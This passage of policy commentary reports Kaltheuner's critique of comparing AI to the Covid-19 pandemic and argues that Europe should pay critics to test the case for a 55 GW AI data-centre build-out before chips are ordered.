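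Some European policymakers have compared AI to the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments took drastic action on partial information. Kaltheuner replies that AI policy rests on disputed assumptions about technology, economics and geopolitics, and that treating these assumptions as facts shuts down a political debate. Large AI spending is also harder to reverse than a lockdown, which a government can lift within weeks. The government cannot easily recover the cost of a data centre or end a long dependence on the company that runs it.

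While European governments arrange permits and grid connections, they could pay critics to test the case for a 55 GW build-out. Spending six months on this before anyone orders the chips need not delay the build-out.
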